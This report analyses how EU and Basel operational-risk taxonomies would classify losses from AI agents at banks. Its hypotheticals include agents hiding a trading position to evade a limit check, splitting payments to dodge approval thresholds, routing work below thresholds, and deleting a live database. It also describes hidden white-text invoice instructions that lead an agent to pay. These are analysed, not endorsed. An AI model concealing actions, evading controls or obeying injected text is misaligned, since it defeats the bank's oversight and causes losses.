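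Category 7.5, "Model implementation and use", belongs to execution, delivery and process management. It covers losses from a correct model that a bank builds into its systems incorrectly or uses "in an incorrect context". For example, a loss belongs in 7.5 if a programmer misplaces a decimal point when coding a correct loan pricing formula, or if a manager uses a formula built for mortgages to price restaurant loans. If the formula itself leaves out a factor that drives defaults, the resulting loss belongs in 4.8.

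The sentence about AI helps with a machine-learning component inside a credit model, but much less with an agent, where the model is one component of a larger system that also has instructions, tools and permissions. The word "could" also leaves the decision to the bank. Because 7.5 has no equivalent sentence, the text gives no guidance on an AI system that works as its maker intended but that the bank has connected to the wrong tools.

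The taxonomy refers to the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, for the meaning of model risk. That law, as amended in 2024, includes model risk in operational risk, along with legal risk and ICT risk. It defines model risk as the risk of loss from decisions based mainly on the output of internal models, where the loss results from errors in designing, building, implementing, using or monitoring them. US supervisors address model risk in separate guidance, so how an AI agent's failure is classified depends partly on which country the bank is in.

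Like the 2011 US guidance, the EU definition is hard to apply to agents because it assumes a decision that follows from a model's output. The invoice agent's choice to pay is arguably such a decision, based on its own reading of the invoice. Arguably, though, a language model running on a supplier's computers is not an "internal" model. The regulation doesn't settle either point.

### When a bank may use the model risk attribute

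The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires banks to attach the model risk attribute to every loss in categories 4.8 and 7.5, allows them to attach it to losses in 7.4 (data management), and prohibits it for all other losses. The bank in Frankfurt can therefore mark the invoice agent's overpayment as model risk only if it files the loss under one of those three categories. It cannot do so under 7.1, the usual category for transaction and data entry errors.

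The model risk attribute is less useful than it looks. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) describes attributes as a way to record a characteristic or cause independently of the Level 1 event type, but the model risk attribute is mostly not independent in this way. It repeats what the category already shows in 4.8 and 7.5, and adds information only in 7.4. Outside these three categories, a bank cannot use it even when a model plainly contributed to the loss.

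Under the annex, a bank must also mark every loss in 4.8 as "Legal risk – Misconduct", and must never use that mark in 7.5. An honest mistake in a formula is therefore recorded as misconduct, but one made in coding the same formula is not. The rule seems to result from treating all of Level 1 type 4 alike. It gives banks a small reason to put borderline AI losses in 7.5, and supervisors who compare the two categories should expect some banks to do so.

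### When supervisors will see the data

Banks already apply the new categories, but supervisors will receive the results later. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting* (2026), which was open for comments until 10 July, proposed replacing tables of totals with a list of individual losses that banks above the size threshold would submit twice a year. The first list would be as of 31 December 2027 and cover losses since the start of the new taxonomy. Until then, banks would report only the seven Level 1 types.

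The Level 2 history will also be short. Banks must sort losses back to 2016 into Level 1 types, which have not changed, but they need not sort losses from before the regulation into Level 2 categories or add attributes to them. Regulators therefore cannot have a comparable figure for category 4.8 before 2028, and the first one will cover little more than a year. If the final rules keep the event-by-event design, though, supervisors will be able to re-sort old losses to answer new questions, which they could not do with a table of totals.

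Jurisdictions outside the EU lack even this. Sharif and Alexander (2026) reported in *EBA supports global op risk taxonomy, but it won’t happen soon* that the EBA would support a worldwide taxonomy, but that other jurisdictions have different priorities and it will not come soon. A bank in New York or Singapore can use the seven Basel types without any category that mentions AI.

### How banks count a loss

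The Basel standard on operational risk capital contains most of the counting rules. Banks usually include only losses of at least €20,000 when they calculate their average annual losses, but national supervisors may raise that minimum to €100,000 for banks with a business indicator above €1 billion. An event below the minimum does not affect the average, however often it happens, unless the bank groups it with others.

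Gross loss is the loss before any recovery. It includes the money that left the bank, the fees of lawyers and advisers hired because of the event, the cost of restoring things to how they were, and provisions, which are sums a bank sets aside in its accounts for a loss it expects. It excludes insurance premiums and money spent on improvements after the event. Net loss is gross loss minus recoveries, and a recovery counts only once the bank has received the money.

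These definitions can produce odd results. If the invoice agent overpays a supplier by €18,000, the event is too small to count. If the bank then spends €7,000 on lawyers who fail to recover the money, the loss is €25,000 and counts. If the bank afterwards spends €500,000 rebuilding the agent to prevent another overpayment, the recorded loss is still €25,000.

Under an additional EU rule, banks leave out any loss that they recover in full within five working days. After a partial recovery in that time, only the rest enters the gross loss. If a supplier returns the whole €43,200 on the fourth working day, the event stays out of the bank's loss data. If it returns the money in the third week, the bank records a gross loss of €43,200 and a later recovery of the same amount. In both cases the agent made the same mistake and the net loss is zero.

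#### Dates

A bank collects up to three dates for each event: when it happened or began, when the bank discovered it, and when the loss entered the accounts. Basel calculations use the accounting date. If our agent overpays in March 2027, a clerk notices in November, and the bank writes the money off in January 2028, the loss counts toward 2028.

Losses from lawsuits take longer to appear in the data. A bank enters a legal loss no later than the date on which it sets aside a reserve for the probable cost, which may be years after the conduct that led to the claim. If an AI agent treats loan applicants unfairly in 2026 and they sue in 2029, the figures for 2026 to 2028 will not show the loss. Anyone who uses loss data to judge a new technology has to allow for this delay, which is longest in the client-related cases that tend to cost the most.

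#### Grouping

One cause can lead to many losses. Suppose the agent misreads one supplier's new layout and overpays 400 invoices by €90 each. The €36,000 total counts if the bank treats the overpayments as one event with a common cause, but not if it treats them as 400 events, because each is far below €20,000. The Basel standard requires banks to have policies for grouped losses, but lets them decide much of what belongs together through those policies. If losses from a common cause fall in several accounting years, the bank allocates each part to the year in which it entered the accounts.

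Deciding whether losses share a cause matters more for an AI agent than for a human clerk, because a clerk's mistakes vary, while an agent may repeat the same mistake in every similar case until somebody notices. There is a good argument for grouping these repeated mistakes into one event. It is harder to say whether two unrelated misreadings by the same language model also share a cause. A bank that decided they did would end up recording all the model's errors as one very large event, while a bank that decided they did not might record nothing, because each loss could fall below the reporting threshold.

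#### What stays out

Operational loss databases leave out near misses and forgone income, meaning money the bank could have earned and didn't, because neither appears in the accounts. In the earlier example, a bank underestimates the default rate and undercharges its borrowers by €8 million a year. No accounting entry shows the missing interest. When the borrowers default, the bank books credit losses, which it must keep out of its operational loss data if its credit risk figures already include them. So a textbook case of model risk may never appear in an operational loss database, even one with a category for model errors.

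In trading, by contrast, if an employee enters an order for the wrong amount and the price moves before anyone corrects the order, the bank counts the loss as operational and adds the market risk attribute. The Commission's list for that attribute also includes positions that exceed a set limit, whatever kind of risk they relate to. A trading error is thus much more visible in loss data than a pricing error of the same size.

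### The industry's own database

Banks also pool their loss records through ORX, the industry association, to compare their losses with their peers'. ORX published a reference taxonomy for event types in 2019, several years before the EU had categories this detailed, and it already included model risk. ORX lobbied for changes to the EBA's draft, and the final EU version has separate categories for data privacy breaches and financial crime, and an attribute for cyber-attacks. In October 2025 ORX gave its members a table that translates between the two taxonomies. A bank that has adopted the ORX taxonomy in full can derive most of its EU entries from its ORX entries.

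ORX keeps separate lists for events, causes and impacts. This suits AI better than a single list, because "an AI agent chose the wrong step" is a cause that could lead to several events. ORX says its event taxonomy lets banks label, for example, financial crime and model risk. It has also added a cyber flag to its own data collection, but its account of these changes doesn't mention AI.

### How far losses affect capital

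A good loss record also lowers the Basel multiplier, as BIS explains, but only down to a floor. If a bank has recorded no losses for ten years, the loss component is zero and the multiplier is ln(e − 1), or about 0.54. The bank in the earlier example, with a business indicator component of €720 million, would then need about €390 million of capital, about €330 million less than with an average loss record.

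The formula uses the total of all losses, whatever their type, so a bank in a country that applies it gains nothing by moving a loss from 4.8 to 7.5 or from external fraud to system failure. The result depends on whether the event counts as an operational loss at all, which is determined by the threshold, the recoveries, the grouping and the boundary with credit risk. The category affects who investigates the failure and how it appears in the statistics.

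Under the BIS text, losses do not affect the capital requirement of banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, unless the national supervisor decides otherwise. Banks in countries that fix the multiplier at 1 must still publish their losses. The Basel disclosure form, also published by the BIS, has rows for the number and net total of losses above €100,000 and for whether the bank uses its losses to calculate capital.

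The EU's decision to fix the multiplier was a large change for its biggest banks, because they could previously calculate operational risk capital with their own models, which drew on their loss history. BNP Paribas's operational risk-weighted assets, which are used to set its capital requirement, rose by 60%, according to Risk.net reporting cited in ORX's *Basel IV finalisation*. The increase shows how much the old models and the new formula can differ for the same bank, but not which is more accurate.

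The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has also chosen a multiplier of 1, in rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In 2023 US supervisors proposed a multiplier of at least 1, so that losses could only raise a bank's requirement. But in September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that a revised proposal would no longer adjust the requirement for past losses.

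Loss data still matter for US bank capital because large banks must report individual losses to the Federal Reserve on Form FR Y-14Q. The Federal Reserve uses these reports to judge whether a bank has enough capital and to build its stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession (McLemore and Mihov, 2025, *AI and Operational Losses*).

### What loss data show about AI so far

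McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and Mihov, of the University of Kansas, used the same confidential records to ask whether banks that invest more in AI lose more money to operational failures. Their data covered 259,408 loss events from 2010 to 2018 at 36 large US bank holding companies, which held about 82% of the industry's assets. Because the banks record losses above different minimums, McLemore and Mihov dropped losses under $20,000, the highest minimum any bank used.

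They measured each bank's AI investment as the share of its US employees whose job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications or awards mention AI skills, using a database of online CVs. The share averaged about 0.065%, or 65 people in a workforce of 100,000. They then compared it with the bank's losses in the following year, scaled by its assets, and adjusted for its size, growth, profitability, debt and several other characteristics.

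McLemore and Mihov found that a bank one standard deviation higher on the AI measure had 24% higher quarterly losses. That is about $12 million a quarter for the median bank in the sample, which has $174 billion in assets. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (Mihov and McLemore, 2025), a shorter account for the Richmond Fed, reports that a bank's quarterly losses would rise by 4% if it increased its AI investment by 10%. Very large losses were also more common, with 22% to 30% more per quarter for a one standard deviation difference in the AI measure, depending on the cut-off.

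#### Did AI cause the losses?

Banks with many failures might hire AI staff to fix them, and carelessly run banks might both rush into AI and lose money. To address these possibilities, McLemore and Mihov looked at where each bank's science and engineering staff had studied as of 2010. Some universities were strong in AI research before banks took much interest in it, and banks that already recruited from them could hire AI graduates more easily when demand rose. That advantage probably had little to do with the banks' operational losses. The AI investment predicted by these recruiting links is also associated with higher losses.

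The method fails if recruiting from those universities affects losses in some other way, for instance because such banks run more complicated technology in general. McLemore and Mihov controlled for links to universities strong in other areas of computer science, for regional labour markets and for each bank's losses before 2010, and the result held. They also found that AI investment did not rise after losses rose, which makes reverse causation unlikely. With only 36 banks, though, it is hard to rule out every other difference between them as an explanation.

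An earlier study, Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), found a similar pattern for financial innovation. Banks that innovated more before or during the 2008 crisis had more severe operational losses during the crisis, especially where risk management was weak. The AI study controls for the number of financial patents a bank holds, so its result does not simply repeat the earlier one.

#### Which kinds of loss rose

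The link was strongest for external fraud, where a pattern that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no connection. It was weaker for clients, products and business practices, at the 5% level, and weaker still for system failures, at the 10% level. Since McLemore and Mihov ran seven tests, one for each event type, the system failure result could easily be luck. The client-related result matters most financially, because that event type accounted for about 70% of total losses by value in the sample.

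They had also expected more losses in execution, delivery and process management, because automated trading and processing can go wrong. The estimate was positive, but the evidence was too weak to distinguish it from zero. This event type includes the categories for failed transactions and model implementation, so the study offers little evidence for or against the idea that AI made banks worse at processing payments in those years.

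McLemore and Mihov give plausible reasons for the types of loss that did rise: new openings for attackers, biased lending decisions that lead to fines and lawsuits, and trouble connecting AI to old computer systems. These are interpretations, because the records sort losses by event type and don't show whether AI was involved. The study therefore compares totals between banks and cannot attribute any single loss to an AI system.

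#### Management and time

The link between AI and losses was weaker at banks with strong, independent risk management. The measure of risk management quality covers only 17 of the 36 banks and ends in 2013, so McLemore and Mihov carried each bank's last score forward to 2018. The direction of the result is believable, but these data limits make its size less reliable.

Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI investment, and the researchers found no significant effect after that. They conclude that the extra losses come mostly from banks adjusting to new systems. With so few banks in the sample, the researchers could have missed a smaller lasting effect, and a bank that keeps replacing its AI systems might never finish adjusting.

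The study's larger limitation is that its sample ends in 2018, before banks had language models of the present kind or agents built on them. Banks then used AI mostly to score things, such as the chance that a card payment was fraudulent, and left the response to staff or ordinary software. The method also misses AI that banks buy from suppliers without hiring specialists, as many now do. The study is good evidence that adopting an earlier kind of AI was expensive for banks in ways that showed up in their loss records, but it is weak evidence about how often a system that makes payments itself will send them to the wrong place.

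## Into which categories would an agent's failures fall?

Seven plausible failures of an AI agent at an EU bank would fall into four of the seven event types, though a careful bank could justify a different category for most of them. Where several categories fit a loss, Article 23 of the EU regulation requires the bank to choose the "most relevant", a phrase the European Commission does not define. Banks may take it to mean either the event that led most directly to the loss or the fault that began the chain of events.

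The classifications below assume that the bank rents its language model from an outside company, and that each loss is large enough to count and stays unrecovered after five working days. Because the model is rented, the ICT and third-party attributes both apply. The third-party attribute covers losses "in relation to" a bank's use of outside services, which includes any loss a rented model helps to cause.

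### Seven failures

| Failure | Event type | Level 2 category | Attributes | Point of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one invoice twice | Execution, delivery and process management | 7.1 Processing/Execution | ICT (not cyber), third-party | An AI model chose the steps, but the bank cannot add the model risk attribute in 7.1 |
| The agent trades beyond a position limit | Execution, delivery and process management | 7.1 Processing/Execution | Market risk, ICT (not cyber), third-party | A human trader who did this on purpose and hid it would fall under internal fraud |
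| Instructions hidden in an invoice lead the agent to pay | External fraud | 2.2 Fraud not committed by clients | ICT (cyber), third-party | 2.1 if the fraudster is also a client, 2.3 if the text corrupts the bank's data |
| The agent gives a customer unsuitable advice | Clients, products and business practices | 4.4 Improper distribution and marketing | Legal risk – Misconduct, ICT (not cyber), third-party | 4.1, which covers duties to customers in general |
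| The underlying AI model misreads an amount | Clients, products and business practices | 4.8 Model methodology | Model risk, Legal risk – Misconduct, ICT (not cyber), third-party | 7.1, because the person overpaid is a supplier, not a client |
| The agent deletes a live database | Business disruption and system failures | 6.1 Infrastructure and system failure | ICT (not cyber), third-party, perhaps business continuity | 7.4 Data management, if the main cost is lost records |
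| Errors follow a supplier's silent model update | Execution, delivery and process management | 7.5 Model implementation and use | Model risk, ICT (not cyber), third-party | 4.8 if the new version is worse, 7.1 if the bank never learns of the update |

Each event also needs a label for the part of the business where it arose. The advice clearly belongs to retail, and the trade to trading and sales. When a bank makes a payment on its own behalf, the Commission assigns the loss to the affected business line. A duplicate payment for cleaning the branches would therefore count as retail, and one for cleaning the head office would probably go under "other business lines".

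The duplicate payment is the easiest to place. Category 7.1 covers transactions that a bank fails to execute correctly, including "fat finger" losses from typing mistakes. The supplier receives €60,000 instead of €30,000 whether a clerk pressed a button twice or an agent skipped a check. The two entries would differ only in their attributes, and even those might match if the clerk used rented payment software.

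#### Misreading an amount

When the agent reads €4,800 as €48,000 on a cleaning company's invoice, the classification depends on whether the bank starts with the event types or the categories. Under Articles 25 to 31, a bank chooses the event type first and then a category within it. Type 4 covers failed obligations to clients, business practices, and the design of products. The misread invoice fits none of these unless one stretches "business practices", so a bank that follows this order would probably arrive at type 7 and then at 7.1. A bank that instead looks through the 26 categories for one that mentions AI will find only 4.8, which is in type 4.

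Category 4.8 is the more informative choice because the model risk attribute comes with it. But it covers errors "in the model itself", and because every language model misreads some invoices, it is unclear when a misreading counts as one. Suppose the bank's validators accepted an error rate of 0.5% and the agent misreads 0.4% of invoices. The model would be working as expected, so the bank could reasonably treat a single misreading as a failed transaction. If the rate rose to 3%, it would be more natural to blame the model. The bank could then put two identical misreadings in different event types because the agent's overall error rate had changed.

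#### Hidden instructions

Suppose a supplier on the approved list hides a line in an invoice, in white text on a white background, stating that staff have already matched the invoice to an order. The agent accepts this and pays €40,000 for work nobody ordered. This is external fraud because the supplier is an outsider who set out to take money.

The Level 2 category is less certain. If the supplier also has an account at the bank, it may count as a client, which would move the loss from 2.2 to 2.1. Both categories exclude fraud that involves stealing or manipulating data, which belongs in 2.3. If the agent only makes the payment, 2.2 seems right. If the text also leads it to write a false "matched" entry in the bank's order records, somebody has maliciously altered data in the bank's systems, and the loss could well belong in 2.3.

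The cyber version of the ICT attribute probably also applies, because the text is written to make the bank's software act against the bank. The same false statement, printed visibly to deceive a clerk, would be ordinary invoice fraud without that attribute.

#### Advice, deletion and updates

Sometimes it matters little which category a bank chooses. If the agent recommends a fund that locks up money for five years to a customer who needs it next spring, the bank could classify the failure under 4.4, which lists mis-selling and inadequate advice, or 4.1, which covers failures of duty more broadly. Both belong to the same event type and carry the same misconduct attribute.

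A deleted database could fall under more than one event type. In a case described by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, an agent called Cursor, powered by Anthropic's Claude model, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. At a bank, a similar deletion could stop payments even though no equipment broke and the database carried out a valid command. If a backup restores everything within an hour, most of the cost comes from the interruption, which suggests event type 6.1. If half a day of payment records is permanently lost, 7.4 fits better, and the bank may add the model risk attribute only under 7.4. The business continuity attribute depends on whether the recovery plan was inadequate.

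A silent update may improve the model in general and still cause errors. The new version might read "04/05" as 5 April, when the bank wrote its instructions to the agent for the old version, which read it as 4 May. Category 7.5, for correct models that a bank implements or uses wrongly, comes close, but the bank correctly implemented the version it tested. How the bank classifies the failure also depends on whether its investigation finds the update, and Deloitte, a consultancy, warns that banks using outside agents often have little visibility into model updates. A bank that never discovers the update would see late-payment penalties for many suppliers, with no apparent connection. It would file them one at a time under 7.1, and most would be too small to count.

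### Can an agent commit internal fraud?

Suppose a trading agent may hold up to €10 million of one company's bonds. It buys €14 million, the price falls by 7.5%, and the bank loses €300,000 on the €4 million excess. The bank files the loss under 7.1 and adds the market risk attribute, which applies whatever the reason for the breach. But suppose the agent had read the limit, recorded part of the purchase under another account so that the limit check would not detect the excess, and kept trading. If a human trader did this, the bank would probably file the loss under 1.2, internal fraud against the institution, which expressly includes rogue trading and the manipulation of positions.

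Under Article 24, an internal fraud loss must come from "acts of a type intended to defraud and misappropriate property" that involve "at least one internal party". The Commission explains an internal party as one "with a direct relationship to the institution" or one for which the institution is "jointly liable". External fraud must involve the same type of act, committed by an external party "without the involvement of an internal party".

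#### Intent

The words "of a type intended" can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, somebody must have meant to defraud. On the looser one, the act need only be of a kind that people commit in order to defraud, such as hiding a position in another account, whether or not this particular actor meant to. The looser reading would let a bank classify an agent's act without settling whether software can intend anything.

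The agent's knowledge of the limit is easier to establish than its intent. Its log may mention the limit and then a plan to avoid it, though the reasoning that a language model writes down does not always match what produced its action. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns about agents that take unexpected actions in pursuit of the goal the bank gave them, and the trading agent may have been trying to earn money for the bank. That does not rule out fraud, since a rogue trader can also hope that the bank will profit, but it makes "misappropriate" an odd word for what happened.

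Deloitte describes an even more awkward possibility, in which several agents learn to route work below approval thresholds without being told to evade controls. Each step complies with policy when reviewed on its own, and no single agent has a plan that a reviewer could call fraudulent.

#### Breaking policy without taking anything

Under the EU text, a knowing breach of policy is not enough to make a loss fraud, even when a person commits it. Suppose a supplier mistakenly bills €80,000 for work worth €30,000. The invoice agent needs approval for payments above €50,000, so it splits the bill into two payments of €40,000 to avoid waiting. The supplier then goes bankrupt, and the bank loses the €50,000 it overpaid. The agent evaded a control, but neither it nor the supplier tried to take the bank's property. The loss therefore belongs in 7.1, as it would if a clerk had split the bill to save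 time.

The Basel Committee's definition is wider. It covers acts intended to defraud, to misappropriate property, "or circumvent regulations, the law or company policy". Under unauthorised activity, its more detailed list includes unauthorised types of transaction that lose money. The Committee added the word "intentional" to the two neighbouring examples, unreported transactions and wrongly valued positions, but not to this one. A bank in Singapore that uses the Basel wording could therefore put the split payment under internal fraud, if it accepts the agent as an internal party, but a bank in Frankfurt could not. An EU bank might argue that the missing words still apply, because the Commission describes its Level 1 types as unchanged from the existing framework, but the text the bank has to apply does not contain them.

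#### The internal party

"A direct relationship to the institution" must exclude clients, because the Commission puts fraud by clients under external fraud. The phrase is therefore narrower than its literal meaning, and presumably covers staff and others who act for the bank, as an agent does. Deloitte recommends treating agents as "accountable actors, similar to human employees", but its proposal concerns identity numbers and logs, which do not give an agent any legal status.

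The words "jointly liable" are stronger evidence on the other side. A bank is jointly liable with somebody who is also liable, and an agent cannot owe damages or appear in court, so the bank alone is liable for what its software does. I would not add anything to the definition to reach a different result, because "party" is a poor description of a program that the bank runs.

Treating agents as internal parties could also, strangely, turn external fraud into internal fraud. If an agent's part in a payment counted as the "involvement of an internal party", every theft through hidden instructions would be internal fraud. A bank could avoid this by reading "involvement" as knowing participation, as it presumably does when a fraudster deceives a clerk, but it would then have to decide in each case what the agent knew.

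The better reading is that a loss caused by an agent acting alone cannot count as internal fraud in the EU. If an employee tells the agent to pay a friend's fake invoices, the employee is the internal party and the loss belongs in category 1.2. An outsider who manipulates the agent commits external fraud.

#### What happens to the loss instead

The hidden bond position goes under 7.1, with the market risk attribute. Under the European Commission's annex, the bank must add the misconduct attribute to every internal fraud and cannot add it to anything in type 7. The entry therefore records an exceeded limit, and the concealment appears only if someone mentions it in the written description.

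Recording agents' concealed trading under 7.1, alongside typing mistakes, would distort comparisons over time. Suppose a bank has ten cases of concealed trading a year, and then replaces half its traders with agents that hide positions just as often. Its recorded internal fraud cases would fall from ten to five, even though concealed trading was as common as before.

There are good arguments against classifying an agent's failures as internal fraud. Banks use internal fraud figures to learn about dishonest staff, and adding software faults would make those figures less useful for that purpose. Calling the agent a fraudster might also draw attention away from the people who set its limits and failed to enforce them. But neither argument helps a bank that wants to know how often its agents work around rules they have read.

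### One chain of events, two answers

Suppose a supplier updates the language model behind a bank's customer service agent. The old version opened a customer's mortgage contract before answering questions about it. The new version sometimes answers without opening it, and wrongly tells several hundred customers that they can repay early for free. They repay, the bank charges them a fee, they complain, and the bank pays €600,000 in compensation.

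A bank that classifies the loss by why it had to pay will find that customers received wrong information. It chooses type 4 and category 4.4, adds the misconduct attribute, and cannot add the model risk attribute. A second bank, with the same supplier and the same loss, classifies it by what went wrong and finds that the instructions no longer suited the model. It chooses type 7 and category 7.5, must add the model risk attribute, and cannot add the misconduct attribute. Both banks have read the regulation carefully and can explain why their choice is the most relevant.

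Suppose that ten banks suffer this loss, and that seven classify it the first way and three the second. Their pooled data will contain €4.2 million of misconduct towards clients and €1.8 million of model risk in processing. No category will contain the full €6 million, and nothing in the data will connect the ten events to one update. The three banks will look worse at managing models than the other seven, although all ten did the same thing. If three of the seven switch to the second classification the next year and the same losses recur, recorded model risk losses will double to €3.6 million.

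The problem also affects research. McLemore and Mihov found a link between AI and some event types but not others, and part of the difference may have come from how banks classify borderline losses. Total losses are safer to compare because they don't change when a bank moves a loss from one type to another.

Careful firms may also classify the same failure differently because they see different facts. Fortune (2026) describes a shopping agent that buys a shirt when its user only asked it to find one. Each company involved sees one part of the transaction, and the payment records contain nothing that links the charge to the original request. If the customer's bank refunds the money, it might record a disputed payment or a suspected fraud. Only someone who could also see the request would know that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

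### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented case of trading software running past its limits involved no AI. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unwanted trading on 1 August 2012. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US brokers.

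Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and had not retested the function.

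When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders for each of them, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

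Under the EU categories, Knight's loss seems to fit best in 6.1, as a system failure, because it began with a badly installed software update and 6.1 lists failed ICT change programmes. The broker also executed orders wrongly, which could point to 7.1, but that category covers change programmes "different from the ICT ones". The market risk attribute applies in either category. The business continuity attribute probably does too, since Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff during such an incident. The model risk attribute does not apply, because a bank cannot use it in either category, and the router followed fixed rules and estimated nothing.

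The SEC's case, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, concerned the missing controls. That would be a third way to describe the loss, but no Level 2 category is just for failed controls. If an AI agent had placed the same orders because it misunderstood an instruction, the loss would move to 7.1, since there would have been no botched software installation. Anyone studying agents that exceed limits would need to search both event types to find Knight and later cases like it.

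### Binance, 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole cryptocurrency worth $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the campaign started in June, when an engineer installed a malicious copy of a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned about other members of the team. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download an infected coding test.

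Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and Binance's own internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

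If Binance were an EU bank, this would be external fraud, with the cyber version of the ICT attribute. The attackers stole data (the credentials) to steal money, so the bank would have to choose between 2.2 and 2.3. Greig also reports that Binance lost time working out during the attack how to revoke access, which points to the business continuity attribute. Two engineers had installed the malicious software, but the attackers deceived them, so few banks would call that internal fraud. The same classification seems right when outsiders take over an AI tool.

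The size of the loss also depends on the counting rules. By 3 November, other platforms and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Frozen money does not yet count as a recovery, so the net loss would stay at $6.34 billion until Binance received the money, and could then fall to about $3.49 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says Binance reported replenishing 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. If Binance paid for this itself, it protected customers without reducing the loss.

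The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. The role of the AI tool is also disputed. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element of the attack and that no other step needed an AI model. Greig attributes the same step mainly to the engineer's compromised computer, but also quotes Binance's statement that "compromised internal AI tooling" was among the techniques. Neither account shows that the tool chose its own steps, so it may not have been an agent.

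The operators of a pooled database with an AI label would have to decide whether to apply it to this event. If they did, this one theft would probably exceed all other AI losses combined, and the $6.34 billion would appear to have been caused by a tool that helped the attackers at one stage. If they didn't, the database's AI losses would omit the most prominent case of attackers exploiting a financial company's own AI.

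### Smaller losses by agents

The agent losses with the clearest public record in 2025 and 2026 happened outside banks. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave away all its holdings of one cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the value at $441,000 and reports that the agent misinterpreted a social media user's plea for a small donation. According to crypto.jobs' *AI Agent Error Costs OpenAI Employee $442K in Crypto Transaction* (2026), the agent sent 52.4 million tokens, about a thousand times the 52,439 it meant to send. Both accounts are thin, and an AI system wrote the OECD summary.

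The two versions lead to different categories. If a financial firm had owned the agent, a slip of three decimal places would be a fat finger loss under 7.1. If the language model misunderstood the user's request, there would be an argument for 4.8. If the plea was a lie meant to extract money, the event could be external fraud under 2.2. The same transfer could therefore belong to any of three event types, because the public ledger records the amount and the recipient but not why the agent sent it.

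CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported in October that banks had detected customers' own agents inside customer accounts, but it did not attribute any loss to them. These agents fall outside the seven cases above because the bank neither built them nor set their limits. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, discusses cases where an agent with valid permission produces an outcome that its user did not authorise. If the bank must compensate the customer, it may have a loss event caused by software it has never examined.

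The lack of a well-documented loss from a bank's own agent is weak evidence that banks have had none. Banks generally report individual losses to supervisors in confidence, and outsiders see only totals. A bank might also not realise that a loss it recorded under 7.1 involved an agent.

### Finding agent failures later

The seven cases fall under external fraud, client-related events, system failures, and execution and processing. An agent that assigns shifts in breach of employment law would add a fifth category, employment practices. Internal fraud would need a dishonest person behind the agent, and damage to physical assets would need an agent that controls equipment, such as the cooling in a computer centre.

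Failures are more spread out at Level 2, where the seven cases fall into six categories and Deloitte's hypothetical examples add more. A customer service agent that reveals one customer's details to another would fall under 4.2, data privacy. An agent that learns a false rule about checking customers' identities could lead to losses under 4.5, financial crime.

Anyone looking for agent failures in EU loss data will therefore have to search by attribute, and the attributes are either too narrow or too broad. A search for model risk would find two of the seven cases, the misread amount and the silent update, because banks cannot use that attribute in the four categories that hold the other five. A search for ICT risk combined with third-party risk could find all seven, but it would also return ordinary IT outages, and it would miss failures of agents that run on a model the bank hosts itself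 when no outside provider is involved. The remaining source is the written description of each event, which helps only if the person who filled it in knew that an agent had acted and mentioned it.

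## Which harms do both systems miss?

Validation and loss data both almost entirely miss lost business, the gradual growth of an agent's authority, and similar agents at many banks acting alike. Validators could notice several other harms that loss data leave out, because validators count errors instead of financial losses.

| Harm | Why loss data leave it out | Would validation notice it? |
|---|---|---|
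| Losses below €20,000 | Too small to count, unless the bank groups them | Yes, if the agent's error rate leaves its accepted range |
| Losses recovered within five working days | EU banks omit them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Near misses | The bank loses no money | Yes, if the bank logs blocked attempts and validators see the log |
| Unauthorised actions that make a profit | There is no loss | Only if validators score the agent's steps as well as its results |
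| Uncompensated harm to customers or other firms | The bank pays nothing | Only if somebody tests for that harm |
| Reputational and strategic damage | Both fall outside the definition of operational risk | Sometimes the error behind it, but not the lost business |
| Gradual widening of an agent's authority | Nothing has gone wrong yet | Only if a new permission triggers a new review |
| Similar agents at many banks acting alike | Each bank's own actions look normal | No |

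### 40,000 mistaken refunds

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt lets an AI customer service agent refund card fees of €12 without asking anyone. After a short outage, staff tell it to refund "customers whose cards were affected". A few hundred cards had failed, but the agent takes the phrase to mean everyone with that type of card and issues 40,000 mistaken refunds, which cost the bank €480,000. The bank could record this in its loss data in several ways.

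| What the bank does | Gross loss | Net loss | Counts towards annual losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the refunds and recovers nothing | €480,000 | €480,000 | Yes |
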